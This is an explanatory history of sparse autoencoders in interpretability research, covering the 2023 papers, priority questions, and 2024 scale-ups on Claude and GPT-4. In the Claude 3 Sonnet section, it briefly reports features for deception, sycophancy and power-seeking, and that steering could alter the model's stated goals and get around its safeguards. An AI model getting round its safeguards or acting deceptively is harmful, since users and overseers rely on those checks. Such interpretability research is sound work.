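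They tried SAEs with half to eight times as many learned features as dimensions. For the main comparison, they used twice as many and scored 150 features per method, with the same mixture of very active and random fragments as before. This time the SAE features scored well above the alternatives in the early layers. The advantage shrank with depth until ICA did about as well by layer 4, and in the last layer the SAE was barely better than the other methods. They suggest that later features may be more complicated, or easier to explain by their effect on the model's predictions, which GPT-4 was not shown.

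The SAE features also did better when the team scored only random fragments, and when they let PCA and ICA keep only a fixed number of their strongest directions for each activation. "Highly interpretable" is still a generous description. The paper lists the first five features from layer 1, in an arbitrary order, with these explanations and scores:

| GPT-4's explanation | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
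| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter W and words beginning with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5, and more weakly personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

The highest-scoring feature is apparently polysemantic, so a good score shows that an explanation predicts a feature's activity but not that the feature stands for one thing. SAEs with fewer learned features than dimensions scored about as well as larger ones, so high scores alone are not evidence of superposition. The larger SAEs did reconstruct more of the activations.

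A different test was to find the features behind a particular behaviour. The team gave Pythia-410M sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with "Bob". They then ran a version in which "Vanessa" replaced "Bob" and recorded the strength of every learned feature. Finally they returned to the original sentence and changed a chosen set of features $F$ to the strengths they had in the Vanessa version:

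$$x' = x + \sum_{j\in F} (\bar{c}_j - c_j)\, d_j$$

Here $c_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ in the original sentence, $\bar{c}_j$ is its strength in the altered one, and $d_j$ is its direction. If a few features carry the information about the name, changing them should make the model's predictions match those for Vanessa. The team used an existing search algorithm to decide which features to change first, averaging over 50 sentences, and measured how far the predictions still were from the target.

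In layer 11, the team could get equally close to the target by changing fewer SAE features than principal components, and the total edit was smaller. An autoencoder trained without the L1 penalty did not have this advantage, which suggests that sparsity was responsible. But the SAEs with the strongest penalties could not get as close to the target in the end, because they had lost some of the information in the activations. The team did not include ICA in this test, although it had been the strongest alternative on interpretability.

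They also studied a few features individually. One was active only on apostrophes, and removing it mainly made the model less likely to predict "s" as the next token. Other features handled the apostrophes in "I'll" and "don't". A feature in the last layer predicted closing brackets, and the team traced which features in earlier layers fed into it by ablating them.

The paper reports what the SAEs missed. When the team replaced the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. This means its average uncertainty about the next token rose from that of an even choice among 25 options to that of an even choice among 40, which is a large loss for a method meant to explain what the model is doing. In SAEs trained on neurons rather than the residual stream, many learned features rarely or never activated. In one such SAE with twice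 as many learned features as neurons, fewer than half of the features were active enough to score.

The December 2022 report described a search for bends in the loss that would indicate the right settings. Cunningham and colleagues instead found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, and took this as some evidence that there may be no single correct way to split activations into sparse features.

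### Anthropic's one-layer model

On 4 October Bricken and colleagues published *Towards Monosemanticity*. They used a much simpler language model than Cunningham's team had, with one layer and 512 neurons, but trained each SAE on about 8 billion activations, at least 160 times as many. They found that more data made features subjectively "sharper". The SAEs ranged in size from 512 to 131,072 learned features, and most of the analysis concerns a run with 4,096.

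The team chose a small model because it could be trained for a long time with little compute, and because only a nearly linear step separates its neurons from its output. The nearly linear step let the team see roughly which tokens each learned feature makes more likely.

They also tried to revive dead units by *resampling* them. At four points early in training, they looked for features that had not been active in the previous 12,500 steps. They gave each one a new direction, copied from an activation that the SAE was reconstructing badly, and made its encoder weights small so that it would respond weakly at first. The main run ended with 168 dead features out of 4,096, plus 292 that were active on fewer than one token in a million. The team left both groups out of the analysis.

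Adam Jermyn, a co-author of the paper, rated 162 features and neurons for interpretability without knowing which were which. He saw examples from the whole range of activation strengths and gave up to 14 points for his confidence in an explanation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the text and the predicted tokens. The median score was 12 for learned features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he could not form a hypothesis. The gap is large, but it comes from one co-author's ratings.

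Features were also more interpretable than neurons in automated scoring by Claude. In another test, Claude read an explanation of each feature or neuron and predicted which tokens it would make more likely. Claude was right 74 percent of the time for features and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

In an experiment described in the appendix, the team shuffled the numbers inside each of the model's weight matrices, destroying everything it had learned, and trained an SAE on the scrambled model. The resulting features had a higher median autointerpretability score than those of the real model. Many of them responded to a single token wherever it appeared, which is very easy to explain and predict. But Jermyn rated the real model's features higher, and Claude's guesses about predicted tokens were no better than chance for the scrambled model.

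Features that reflect only the text can therefore get high autointerpretability scores. The September paper had no scrambled control, so its scores are also harder to interpret. Its SAEs did best in the early layers, where activations are closest to the identity of the current token, so single-token features may account for some of their lead. The tests that changed the model's predictions are better evidence.

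Bricken and colleagues put much of their effort into testing individual features. One feature responded to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 percent of the training text but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98 percent of those on which it was strongly active. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. When the team gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the feature at its maximum, the model continued in Arabic. The most similar neuron responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so someone who examined only neurons would have missed the feature. The team notes that it chose this feature and a few others because they were easy to analyse.

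The team was less confident about how much of the model the features explained. Replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction preserved 79 percent of the layer's contribution to predicting text, and a far larger SAE, with 131,072 learned features, preserved 94.5 percent. These figures are relative to a model with the layer switched off entirely, which the team admits is an especially bad baseline. They could reach similarly high percentages by training a new model with a small layer of neurons, so the missing 21 percent is more serious than it sounds.

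### Splitting features and matching them across models

The larger SAEs found more features and also split some that the smaller ones had found into several, which Bricken and colleagues call *feature splitting*. The SAE with 512 learned features had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The SAE with 4,096 had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

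The three base64 features looked like duplicates at first, but one turned out to respond more to letters and another to digits. This distinction is useful to the model because two digits in a row usually become one token, so after a token with a single digit, the next is unlikely to begin with another. The third feature responded to base64 that encodes ordinary text, a category nobody on the team had thought to look for.

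Feature splitting weakened the idea that a layer has a definite number of features. Counting them had been one of the aims of the December report. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a model may contain tight clusters of similar features, and that a small SAE summarises each cluster while a larger one separates its members. If so, the exact size of the SAE matters less than researchers had feared. But one of the large runs had more than a hundred features that responded mainly to "the" in different contexts. The team thought the model probably makes at least some of these distinctions, though it could not be sure whether the L1 penalty encourages the SAE to make the others.

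To test whthe learned features were arbitrary, the team trained a second language model with the same design and data but different random starting weights, and trained SAEs on that too. For each feature in one model, they found the feature in the other whose activity correlated most closely with it. The median correlation of these best matches was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons matched the same way. Part of the gap may arise because each feature had 4,096 possible matches and each neuron had only 512. The result still suggests that the features are more reproducible than the neurons, though the test was a mild one because both models learned from the same text.

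### Nanda's replication

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, repeated the main experiment on an open one-layer model with 2,048 neurons. Nanda (2023), in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, trained SAEs with 16,384 learned features on 2 billion tokens, which took about 12 hours on one graphics processor. He released two of them with a tutorial and rough training code. Anthropic's team had discussed its early results with him and advised him on training, so his work tested whether the result held elsewhere but was not a completely separate discovery.

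The core results held up. After he set aside the very rare features, six of the first eight he examined seemed interpretable. His SAE preserved 92 percent of the layer's contribution, measured against switching the layer off. He also gave a better baseline, replacing every activation with the average, which preserved 25 percent without any features. The SAE recovered about 89 percent of the remaining 75 percent.

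About 92 percent of the features Nanda's SAE learned were spread over many neurons, while 4 percent came mostly from one. The SAE also used fairly different directions to detect a feature and to rebuild it, with a median cosine similarity of 0.5. Cunningham's team had forced the two directions to be the same. Nanda argued that this is a mistake when features overlap, because the best direction for detecting a feature has to avoid interference from other features.

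Nanda also found that about 60 percent of his learned features were active on fewer than one token in 10,000, and that these rare features had nearly identical encoder directions. On one input, 95 percent of the rare features became active together. A new SAE with a different random initialization produced the same direction, which made him doubt that it was just a quirk of training. When he prevented the SAE from using that direction, another cluster formed around a new one.

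A reader suggested that these features were dying but not yet dead. A feature's weights change only when it is active, so they change more slowly as it becomes active less often. Features pushed to be active as rarely as possible would also tend to converge on the same direction. Nanda found this persuasive. Templeton, Batson and Henighan followed up on Nanda's observation in a later note on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, reporting that most features in very wide SAEs ended up in such a cluster.

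### How far the two papers agree

Shortly after Anthropic's paper appeared, one of the September paper's co-authors compared the two in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* (2023). The table draws on that comparison and on both papers.

| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, with 6 and 24 layers | Custom model with 1 layer |
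| Parameters outside the token tables | 19 million and 300 million | About 200,000, by the comparison's estimate |
| Activations studied | Mainly the residual stream, 512 or 1,024 wide | 512 neurons |
| SAE training data | 5 to 50 million activations | About 8 billion activations |
| SAE training | Under an hour on one A40 processor | 1 million steps of 8,192 activations |
| Dead units | Left alone | Resampled |
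| Interpretability checks | Automated scores against neurons, random directions, PCA and ICA | Blind human ratings and automated scores against neurons; scrambled model |
| Checks on the model's behaviour | Ablation; changing features in the Alice and Bob task | Ablation; holding features at high values |
| Headline result | Higher scores than other methods, especially in early layers | Median human rating of 12 for features and 0 for neurons |

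The two teams' agreement is stronger evidence because they studied different parts of different models, with different encoders and very different amounts of data. The shared result is therefore unlikely to come from a peculiarity of the residual stream or of one-layer models. The papers also fill gaps in each other's evidence, since Cunningham's team studied models with several layers and Anthropic had human ratings and the scrambled control.

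The teams started from related ideas, though. The comparison describes both as following the Conjecture report, although the comparison's author did not know how directly that report had inspired Anthropic. Anthropic's paper gives its own account of who deserves credit. The September paper came out a matter of weeks before Anthropic's, but Trenton Bricken had replicated Conjecture's artificial-data results by early June, so Anthropic was already working on SAEs before the July posts appeared.

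Both teams used an SAE with an L1 penalty and judged it largely by whether its features made sense to a person or a language model. Neither team could say what fraction of a model's true features it had found. Neither compared SAEs with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to detect a chosen property, such as deception. A probe is the obvious alternative for someone who already knows what to look for, and later critics tested SAEs against it. Changing a name in a sentence or making a model write Arabic shows that the features have effects, but not that they help with a task that other methods do badly.

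The teams also disagreed about how much computing the method needed. Cunningham and colleagues said it needed orders of magnitude less than training the language model. That was true of their SAEs, which had at most eight learned features per dimension. Bricken and colleagues considered an SAE with about 20 billion parameters, which would have 100 learned features for each of the 10,000 neurons in a layer. Many of those features would be so rare that finding them might take a large share of the language model's training text, and training the SAE could take more computing than training the model.

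Bricken and colleagues nevertheless thought that much of the remaining work in mechanistic interpretability would now be difficult engineering of the kind frontier laboratories do well. Small groups had got this far with one graphics processor and some donated credits, but they could not easily apply the method at the scale of a frontier laboratory. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) reported Anthropic's next results eight months later in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, and recalled that whether the method could be scaled had been a major concern.

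## What the written record says about who influenced Anthropic

Conjecture published its report almost ten months before Anthropic published its SAE paper in October 2023. The report may have influenced Anthropic, but the dates alone do not show that it did. Both groups had started from the paper by Elhage and colleagues, so they may have worked in parallel. Anthropic may also have been heading for SAEs already, in which case it would have reached them without Conjecture's report.

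The record should look different under each of these accounts. If Anthropic followed Conjecture, its work on SAEs should have begun after December 2022, and the people who started it should have known about Conjecture's results. If the teams worked in parallel, there should be little sign that either relied on the other. If Anthropic would have tried SAEs anyway, someone there should have had reasons to try them that didn't come from Conjecture.

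Most of the dates below come from the papers and posts themselves. The dates of Trenton Bricken's jobs come from his CV, and the rest come from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* and *Circuits Updates — July 2023*, which are informal notes on unfinished work.

| Date | Outside Anthropic | At Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Bricken begins a stay at a neuroscience centre in Berkeley | Elhage and colleagues publish *Toy Models of Superposition*, with dictionary learning as one of three remedies |
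| December 2022 | Conjecture proposes SAEs as the way to do it; Bricken comments on the draft | |
| January 2023 | Sharkey and colleagues start follow-up work on a smaller model | Bricken arrives as a resident |
| 30 April 2023 | They post the follow-up | |
| May 2023 | | Anthropic reports that it is focusing on dictionary learning |
| June 2023 | Cunningham and Riggs Smith replicate Conjecture's results and mention a replication by Bricken | |
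| July 2023 | They post results on Pythia-70M | Anthropic's notes have no entry on dictionary learning |
| September 2023 | Cunningham and colleagues release their paper | |
| 4 October 2023 | | Bricken and colleagues publish *Towards Monosemanticity* |

Employees of a startup wrote the one main 2022 write-up on SAEs for language models, though a common short version of this history credits independent researchers with inventing them that year. The independents began posting in 2023 and presented their first posts as replications, as in *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* (2023). An obscure earlier proposal could still turn up, but when Bricken and colleagues surveyed previous work, they listed no other attempt from 2022 to use SAEs against superposition.

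People who followed the field closely also got the order wrong. One reader, who reviewed Conjecture's report after Anthropic's paper came out, thought the paper had come first. After someone explained that the report could not be a reproduction of Anthropic's results, the reader apologised and rewrote the review, which now describes the report as an early paper that Anthropic "then built on". The dates are consistent with that description but don't prove that Anthropic built on the report.

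### What was new in December 2022

In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field applied sparse dictionary learning to photographs. They looked for a set of small image patterns such that adding only a few of them together, each at some strength, would approximate any patch of a natural scene. The patterns they found were mostly short edges at various positions and angles, much like those that cells in the visual cortex respond to. Their method, known as *sparse coding*, searches for the best strengths separately for every patch. An SAE instead computes the strengths in one step, using the same weights for every input.

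Other researchers later applied sparse coding to language. Bricken and colleagues cite Faruqui and colleagues and Arora and colleagues, who both used it to find structure in word embeddings. A sparse code might represent the embedding of "spring" as a sum of directions for seasons, metal coils and sources of water. Subramanian and colleagues did similar work with an SAE. These embeddings are the same wherever a word appears, unlike a language model's activations, which depend on the rest of the text. In 2021 Yun and colleagues, including Olshausen, applied dictionary learning to the residual stream of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models.

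So the complaint that researchers on internet forums rediscovered published work has some basis. Conjecture's report cites Olshausen and Field but not the papers on word embeddings or Yun and colleagues' 2021 paper, which was more than a year old when the report was posted. Anthropic's team may also have come to some of this literature late. Its May 2023 notes list Yun and colleagues' paper as part of the progress that other groups had made on superposition "in the last few months".

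Conjecture's researchers introduced sparse coding as a known family of methods, not their own invention, and pointed readers to a textbook proof that it can work. They posted their report mainly to share that the simplest version was enough, at least on artificial data. The report was also the first work in Bricken and colleagues' survey to apply an SAE to a transformer, and it connected the method to the explanation of polysemantic neurons that Elhage and colleagues had published three months earlier.

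That seems a good answer on priority but a weaker one to the complaint about isolation, because the missing paper might have been useful. According to Anthropic, Yun and colleagues had already recovered many interpretable features from a transformer. Conjecture's team could not be sure that its SAEs had found the right features in a language model, so evidence that a closely related method had worked on one would have been reassuring.

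### How Anthropic gave credit

Bricken and colleagues describe their SAE as similar to Conjecture's. In their related work section, they add that Sharkey and colleagues "deserve credit for focusing on dictionary learning and especially the sparse autoencoder approach", whereas Anthropic had been exploring it as only one of several approaches in parallel.

Bricken and colleagues generously credit Conjecture with concentrating on the right method while Anthropic was still trying several, but they do not say that Anthropic learned of the method from Conjecture or that Conjecture's results persuaded anyone at Anthropic. The statement that Anthropic was trying several approaches is plausible, because the paper describes what happened to the others. Brian Chen, a co-author, ran the experiments that persuaded the team to give up on building models without superposition. Classical dictionary learning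 had serious problems with overfitting (fitting accidents of the training data).

Elsewhere in the paper, the team describes the outside reports as an independent response to *Toy Models of Superposition*, which supports the account that the two groups worked in parallel. Conjecture's researchers also wrote that Anthropic's recent results had motivated their search, so the two groups agree on where the work began.

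The groups were in contact with each other, so "independent" can only be meant loosely. Bricken commented on Conjecture's draft in 2022, and by May 2023 Sharkey and colleagues had given Anthropic comments on its dictionary-learning work. Olshausen and four of the September paper's five authors (Cunningham, Riggs Smith, Ewart and Huben) gave feedback on Anthropic's October paper. Cunningham was working at Anthropic by the time Templeton and colleagues published in May 2024. In *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, one of the September authors recalls that both teams seemed pleasantly surprised to find they were working along similar lines. They must have found out fairly early, since Cunningham and Riggs Smith already knew about Bricken's replication at the beginning of June.

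The groups worked separately but read each other's results and drafts along the way. Their agreement is therefore slightly weaker as a replication, and they could have influenced each other in ways their citations don't show.

Anthropic's summary of Conjecture's work contains a mistake. Bricken and colleagues write that Sharkey and colleagues trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer, but the language model in the December report had six layers, as did the much smaller one in *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report* (2023), the post that accompanied the April slides. The mistake may have arisen because Conjecture trained each SAE on a single layer, and the report's main charts covered only one layer. It makes Conjecture's experiments sound closer to Anthropic's, which did use a one-layer model, but it doesn't affect who had the idea first.

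Anthropic has been less careful in material for a general audience. In an information sheet, it claims that its interpretability team "pioneered" the use of dictionary learning to study the inner workings of AI models. This contradicts the related-work section of its own paper, which cites earlier uses of dictionary learning on transformers by Yun and colleagues and by Conjecture, a startup. The sheet does not mention that a startup was involved. Anthropic could more fairly claim to have pioneered the method at scale.

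### Trenton Bricken's two routes to SAEs

Anthropic's paper ends with an unusually detailed statement of contributions, which credits Bricken with first implementing SAEs at Anthropic and advocating them as a way to do dictionary learning. The history of SAEs at the company therefore depends a good deal on what he knew and when he arrived.

Bricken was a doctoral student at Harvard who worked on sparsity in brains and artificial networks. In 2022 he was studying what happens when a network trains on noisy data, work he later included in his thesis. *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (Bricken, 2025) explains that such a network becomes sparse without an L1 penalty, because noise can switch a unit on by accident and corrupt the network's output. Training therefore pushes most units well below their activation threshold, where noise rarely switches them on.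 The units that do respond do so strongly, so noise is unlikely to switch them off.

Bricken tested this by training autoencoders to restore small colour photographs after he had added noise. They had one hidden layer of 10,000 units for images made of 3,072 numbers, or about three times as many units as dimensions. With enough noise, some units became edge detectors, similar to the patterns that Olshausen and Field had found. So before Conjecture posted anything, Bricken was already training wide autoencoders with ReLUs and few active units, which are very similar to SAEs. He trained them on images, though, and not on the activations of a language model.

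Conjecture cited this work. Its researchers found that autoencoders trained with noise also recovered the true features in their artificial data. They had hoped that a little noise would make the right L1 penalty easier to find, but it barely affected the range of penalties that worked. The right amount of noise was harder to find than the right penalty, and recovery was usually very slightly worse, so they left noise out. Ideas were therefore passing in both directions before Bricken joined Anthropic.

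Sources differ on when Bricken joined Anthropic. His CV lists him as a visiting researcher at Berkeley from September 2022 to January 2023, and as a resident at Anthropic from January 2023. But on the Dwarkesh Podcast of 28 March 2024, when the host suggested that he had been in the field for a year and a half, Bricken answered, "At Anthropic, yeah." That would mean he joined in the autumn of 2022.

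The difference matters because Conjecture's report appeared in between. If Bricken arrived in the autumn, Anthropic could have trained its first SAEs before he saw Conjecture's draft. If he arrived in January, Anthropic's work on SAEs probably began afterwards. The CV is the better source because it gives start and end dates for the Berkeley post and dates from his first months at Anthropic, since it lists a paper due to appear in mid-2023 as in press. The podcast figure came from the host and is an understandable rounding-up of about fifteen months.

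The evidence so far fits the view that Anthropic followed. The person who introduced SAEs there had read Conjecture's draft a few weeks before he started work. He also replicated its experiments on artificial data sometime before June.

But Bricken had another route to the same idea. On the podcast, he said that he had worked with Olshausen at Berkeley on sparse coding, "which is literally what we've been doing since". He described his own research and the Anthropic team's as running in parallel. In his thesis, he likewise wrote that the method builds directly on sparse coding from research on how the brain represents images. He doesn't mention Conjecture in the thesis introduction or in his account on the podcast of how he came to Anthropic. The omission isn't strong evidence, since both were for general audiences and neither was meant to assign credit. Still, someone with this background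 could easily have suggested SAEs without prompting.

The timing of Bricken's hiring also suggests that Anthropic chose a specialist in sparse representations before its staff could have read that SAEs recover features from superposition. Bricken met Tristan Hume by chance at a conference. Hume was a researcher on Anthropic's interpretability team and led an early version of the project that became *Towards Monosemanticity*. Bricken sent him drafts of a paper on sparsity in networks, and their conversations led to the residency, although Bricken still had to pass the usual interviews. For him to start in January, most of this must have happened before Conjecture's report came out in mid-December.

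Conjecture could have given Bricken evidence that a sparse autoencoder can recover a known set of features when there are more features than dimensions, which was the question that mattered for superposition. His own experiments had shown that sparse autoencoders find sensible patterns in images, but had not tested this. The Conjecture team had found the result slightly surprising, and so had reason to think that others would too. Bricken, a new resident, could have used it to persuade his colleagues, and the word "advocated" in the contributions statement suggests that some of them needed persuading. There is no record of whether he did use it.

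### Anthropic's choice of method in 2023

In May 2023 Anthropic's team announced that it was focusing on dictionary learning. It explained that, after several months of its own ad hoc experiments, it had concluded that superposition would not have an easy solution and that it needed a more systematic effort. The team was building infrastructure for a large investigation, which it hoped would either find superposition in real models or provide strong evidence against the approach. It noted that Sharkey and colleagues at Conjecture had also investigated the approach, but did not give their results as a reason for its decision.

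The notes do show that Conjecture's work had affected how the team thought about the details. One example is the problem of choosing how many features to look for. Anthropic's researchers thought that Conjecture's signs of success left the answer unclear, and suggested choosing the number that gives the simplest description of the data. They wrote the activations as a product of two tables, $A = SD$, where $D$ lists the feature directions and $S$ lists how strongly each feature is active on each data point. They then measured how much information it takes to write down both tables:

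$$I = -\sum_{s\in S}\log p_S(s)\;-\;\sum_{d\in D}\log p_D(d)$$

Here $p_S$ and $p_D$ are the frequencies of the values in each table, so common values take little space to record. Adding directions makes $D$ longer, so it takes more space. But it can also make $S$ sparser, and a table full of zeros takes very little space. The best number of features should be the one where these effects balance.

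This worked on artificial data with 32 dimensions. For a given reconstruction error, the descriptions with the true number of features needed the least information. They also had the highest MMCS, the score that the notes credit Sharkey and colleagues with introducing. Anthropic was thus using Conjecture's measure to check its own answer to a problem that both teams had met. By October, Anthropic still had no compelling sign that the approach worked on real data.

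For that experiment, the researchers used a classical form of dictionary learning instead of an SAE. The algorithm alternates between finding the best sparse strengths for each data point with the directions fixed and improving the directions with the strengths fixed, until they settle. Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, two members of the team, were uneasy about such methods and saw this as a reason to prefer the kind of SAE that Sharkey and colleagues had explored. But the team had found SAEs more fragile and more sensitive to their settings, and hoped to find a method with the advantages of both.

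This passage is the best evidence in the record that Conjecture influenced Anthropic's method. To explain the kind of method they were leaning towards, Anthropic's researchers pointed to Conjecture's version. But the passage also suggests that the influence was limited. A little over five months after the report, and about four months after Bricken's arrival, Anthropic had tried SAEs and was still undecided, so Conjecture's success on artificial data had evidently not been enough to convince its researchers.

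The changes between May and October are harder to trace. Bricken and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to work inside Anthropic, especially by Bricken and Adly Templeton, who tested many settings, introduced resampling of dead units, and established how much additional training data helped. This work addressed the fragility that the team had complained about in May. The team also read the independent researchers' posts of June and July, since its paper summarises them, but nothing the team wrote suggests that those posts led it to choose SAEs.

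The July notes cover how small networks memorise data, which features would matter most for safety, and how attention works in a toy model. They do not mention dictionary learning, although the team must have been well into the project by then. The lack of Anthropic publications about SAEs before December 2022 is therefore poor evidence that nobody there had considered them.

According to a later note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's research into dictionary learning began on a model trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, because the team expected it to be easier than a language model. Seven of the people who wrote *Towards Monosemanticity*, including Bricken, took part in such early experiments with both SAEs and more traditional methods. Any records Anthropic has of when the first of these experiments took place would settle whether its work on SAEs began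 before or after Conjecture's report.

### Sharkey's estimate

Sharkey, one of the people responsible for Conjecture's work, is the only person to have put a number on its influence. In a comment posted under the December report during a review of posts from 2022, he guessed that the report had put Anthropic and others working on superposition between 0.1 and 4 months ahead of where they would have been without it.

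Sharkey's range runs from about three days to four months. If all four months of delay had fallen on *Towards Monosemanticity*, the paper would have appeared in February 2024 instead of October 2023. Sharkey didn't explain how he arrived at the range, and nobody could have measured the delay.

He had a stake in the answer, as the report's first author and the supervisor of the September paper. In the same comment he argued that the outcome partly vindicated Conjecture's policy of publishing quick, rough results, which he thought had been unfairly criticized. One would therefore expect him to guess high. Instead he guessed four months at most and allowed that there might have been hardly any effect, which is more believable than a larger claim from him would be. He had also been in direct contact with Anthropic about this work, so he knew more than most outsiders, though he would not have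 known everything the laboratory had tried.

The rest of the record makes the lower part of the range more plausible than the upper part. Anthropic had named dictionary learning as a remedy before Conjecture was a competitor in this area, and had probably recruited a sparse-coding specialist before the report appeared. It was also slow to commit to SAEs after reading about them. The lack of Conjecture's results would have delayed Anthropic by several months only if it had led Bricken to hold back from SAEs or kept him from interesting his colleagues in them. That is possible, but he was already training very similar networks. Anthropic would most likely have reached SAEs during 2023 without Conjecture, perhaps a few weeks later and with less confidence at the start.

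The same reasoning suggests that chance played a larger part than Conjecture did. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Bricken said that if he had not run into Hume, he would probably still have applied to Anthropic eventually, but at least a year later. If his arrival brought SAEs to Anthropic, a conversation between conference sessions could have brought the work forward by more than the top of Sharkey's range. Someone else on the team might have tried SAEs in the meantime. Bricken recalled that there were many ideas around when he joined, and that the team mainly needed someone to carry them out.

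All of this concerns how Anthropic came to use SAEs on a small model. Outside results had a more visible role in the separate decision about whether to spend far more on large ones. In their October paper, Bricken and colleagues gave two reasons to hope that SAEs would work on larger models: some preliminary results of their own and the experiments Cunningham's team had done on Pythia.

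## Training runs on Claude, GPT-4 and Gemma

Training an SAE on a frontier model takes far more compute than the studies of 2022 and 2023 used. Each learned feature needs one weight per dimension to detect it and another to rebuild the activation from it. The SAE that Bricken and colleagues imagined for a 10,000-neuron layer would therefore have 20 billion parameters, while the largest they trained had about 134 million. Training at the larger size requires the kind of engineering that frontier laboratories do well.

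Small groups also could not record activations from Claude or GPT-4, because both models are proprietary. Between April and August 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published work on SAEs for models far larger than those in the 2023 papers. Researchers have since changed the SAEs they train and what they use them for, so the results below show the state of the method in 2024.

### Claude 3 Sonnet

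On 21 May 2024 Templeton and colleagues described three SAEs they had trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, and all three worked on the residual stream halfway through the model. The residual stream is narrower than a layer of neurons, so studying it takes less compute, and the team expected the middle of the model to hold the most interesting abstract features. They did not disclose the model's size.

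The SAEs still used a ReLU and an L1 penalty, with one change. The team multiplied each feature's strength by the length of its direction before adding up the penalty:

$$\lambda \sum_i f_i\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

With this change, the directions no longer need to have length one.

Finding the settings for the largest SAE by trial and error would have taken too much computation, so the team trained many smaller SAEs and looked for *scaling laws*, regular relationships between the amount of computation and the results. The computation needed to train an SAE is roughly proportional to the number of features times the number of training steps, so for a fixed amount of computation, twice as many features means half as many steps. For each amount, the team found the combination with the lowest loss. That loss fell approximately as a power of the amount of computation, and the best number of features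 grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. The team used these trends to decide how long to train the 34-million-feature SAE.

This makes SAE training predictable only in terms of the SAE's own loss. Low loss tended to go with interpretable features, though the team had little confidence that loss was the best measure to optimise.

Each of the three SAEs had fewer than 300 active features on an average token and reproduced at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. About 2 percent of the features were dead in the smallest SAE, 35 percent in the middle one and 65 percent in the largest. The largest therefore had eight times as many features as the middle one but only about four times as many live ones, roughly 12 million compared with 2.7 million.

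The best-known feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly all of its strongest activations were on references to the bridge, and weaker ones included references to similar bridges and other tourist attractions. It responded to descriptions of the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the team had trained the SAE only on text. When they held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, a technique they call *feature steering*, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

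A feature for errors in code is better evidence, because the team tried harder to find out what it represented. It was active on a variable misspelled "rihgt" in three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It was also active on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions. When the team held it at a high value, Claude reported an error in a correct program. When they held it at a large negative value, Claude ignored a real bug and gave the output the program would have produced without the bug. Another feature represented addition. When the team held it at a high value, Claude gave 3 as the output of a program that multiplied 1 by 2.

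The team chose these examples because they were easy to interpret or interesting. For a fairer comparison, they picked 100 features and 100 neurons at random and had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, explain them and predict their activity. On average, its predictions were significantly more accurate for the features. For 82 percent of the features tested, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation with the feature above 0.3, so most of them did not simply duplicate a neuron. The team had more trouble measuring whether a feature is active every time its concept appears, which matters to anyone who wants to use features as warnings.

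Templeton and colleagues also found features connected with security vulnerabilities, bias, deception, power-seeking and dangerous content such as making bioweapons. Several concerned sycophancy, which means flattering people or agreeing with them too readily. They distinguished a feature for sycophantic praise from one for sarcastic praise. Steering could change the model's stated goals and get around its safeguards. But Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into these features, because a model can have a feature for lying without lying itself. They also acknowledged that their list of features was incomplete and that they had no rigorous way to check whether it faithfully described the model's computations.

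### Three remedies for shrinkage

Anthropic's SAEs kept the L1 penalty and so remained subject to shrinkage. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each looked for ways to avoid it.

A ReLU makes this difficult. Suppose that, before the ReLU, an encoder gives five learned features the values 2.0, 1.2, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.4. Only the first two features are present, with strengths of 2.0 and 1.2, and the small positive values come from interference. The ReLU removes only the negative value, which leaves two false features active. Subtracting 0.3 from every value before applying the ReLU removes them, but it also lowers the estimates for the real features to 1.7 and 0.9. All three remedies separate deciding which features are active from estimating how strong they are.

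**TopK.** The simplest remedy is to keep the $k$ largest values and set the rest to zero. With $k=2$, the example gives 2.0 and 1.2, as it should. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, adopted this rule at OpenAI from a 2013 paper by Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey:

$$f = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_e(x-b)\big), \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$$

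The rule guarantees sparsity, so the loss doesn't need a penalty, which would push the strengths down. Researchers can also set the number of active features directly, instead of adjusting $\lambda$ until they get roughly the number they want.

The OpenAI team tested whether TopK removed shrinkage. They took trained SAEs, fixed the feature directions and the choice of active features, and searched for the feature strengths that best rebuilt each activation. For SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, the best strengths were higher on average than the ones the SAE had given. TopK SAEs had no such bias.

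TopK's drawback is that $k$ is the same for every token. With $k=2$, it would keep a false feature if only one in the example were really present, and lose a real one if three were. Gao and colleagues thought this was probably not ideal and would have preferred to fix only the average number of active features.

**Gating.** Google DeepMind's team had published a different solution in April. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the first version of their paper on gating, gave the encoder two parts:

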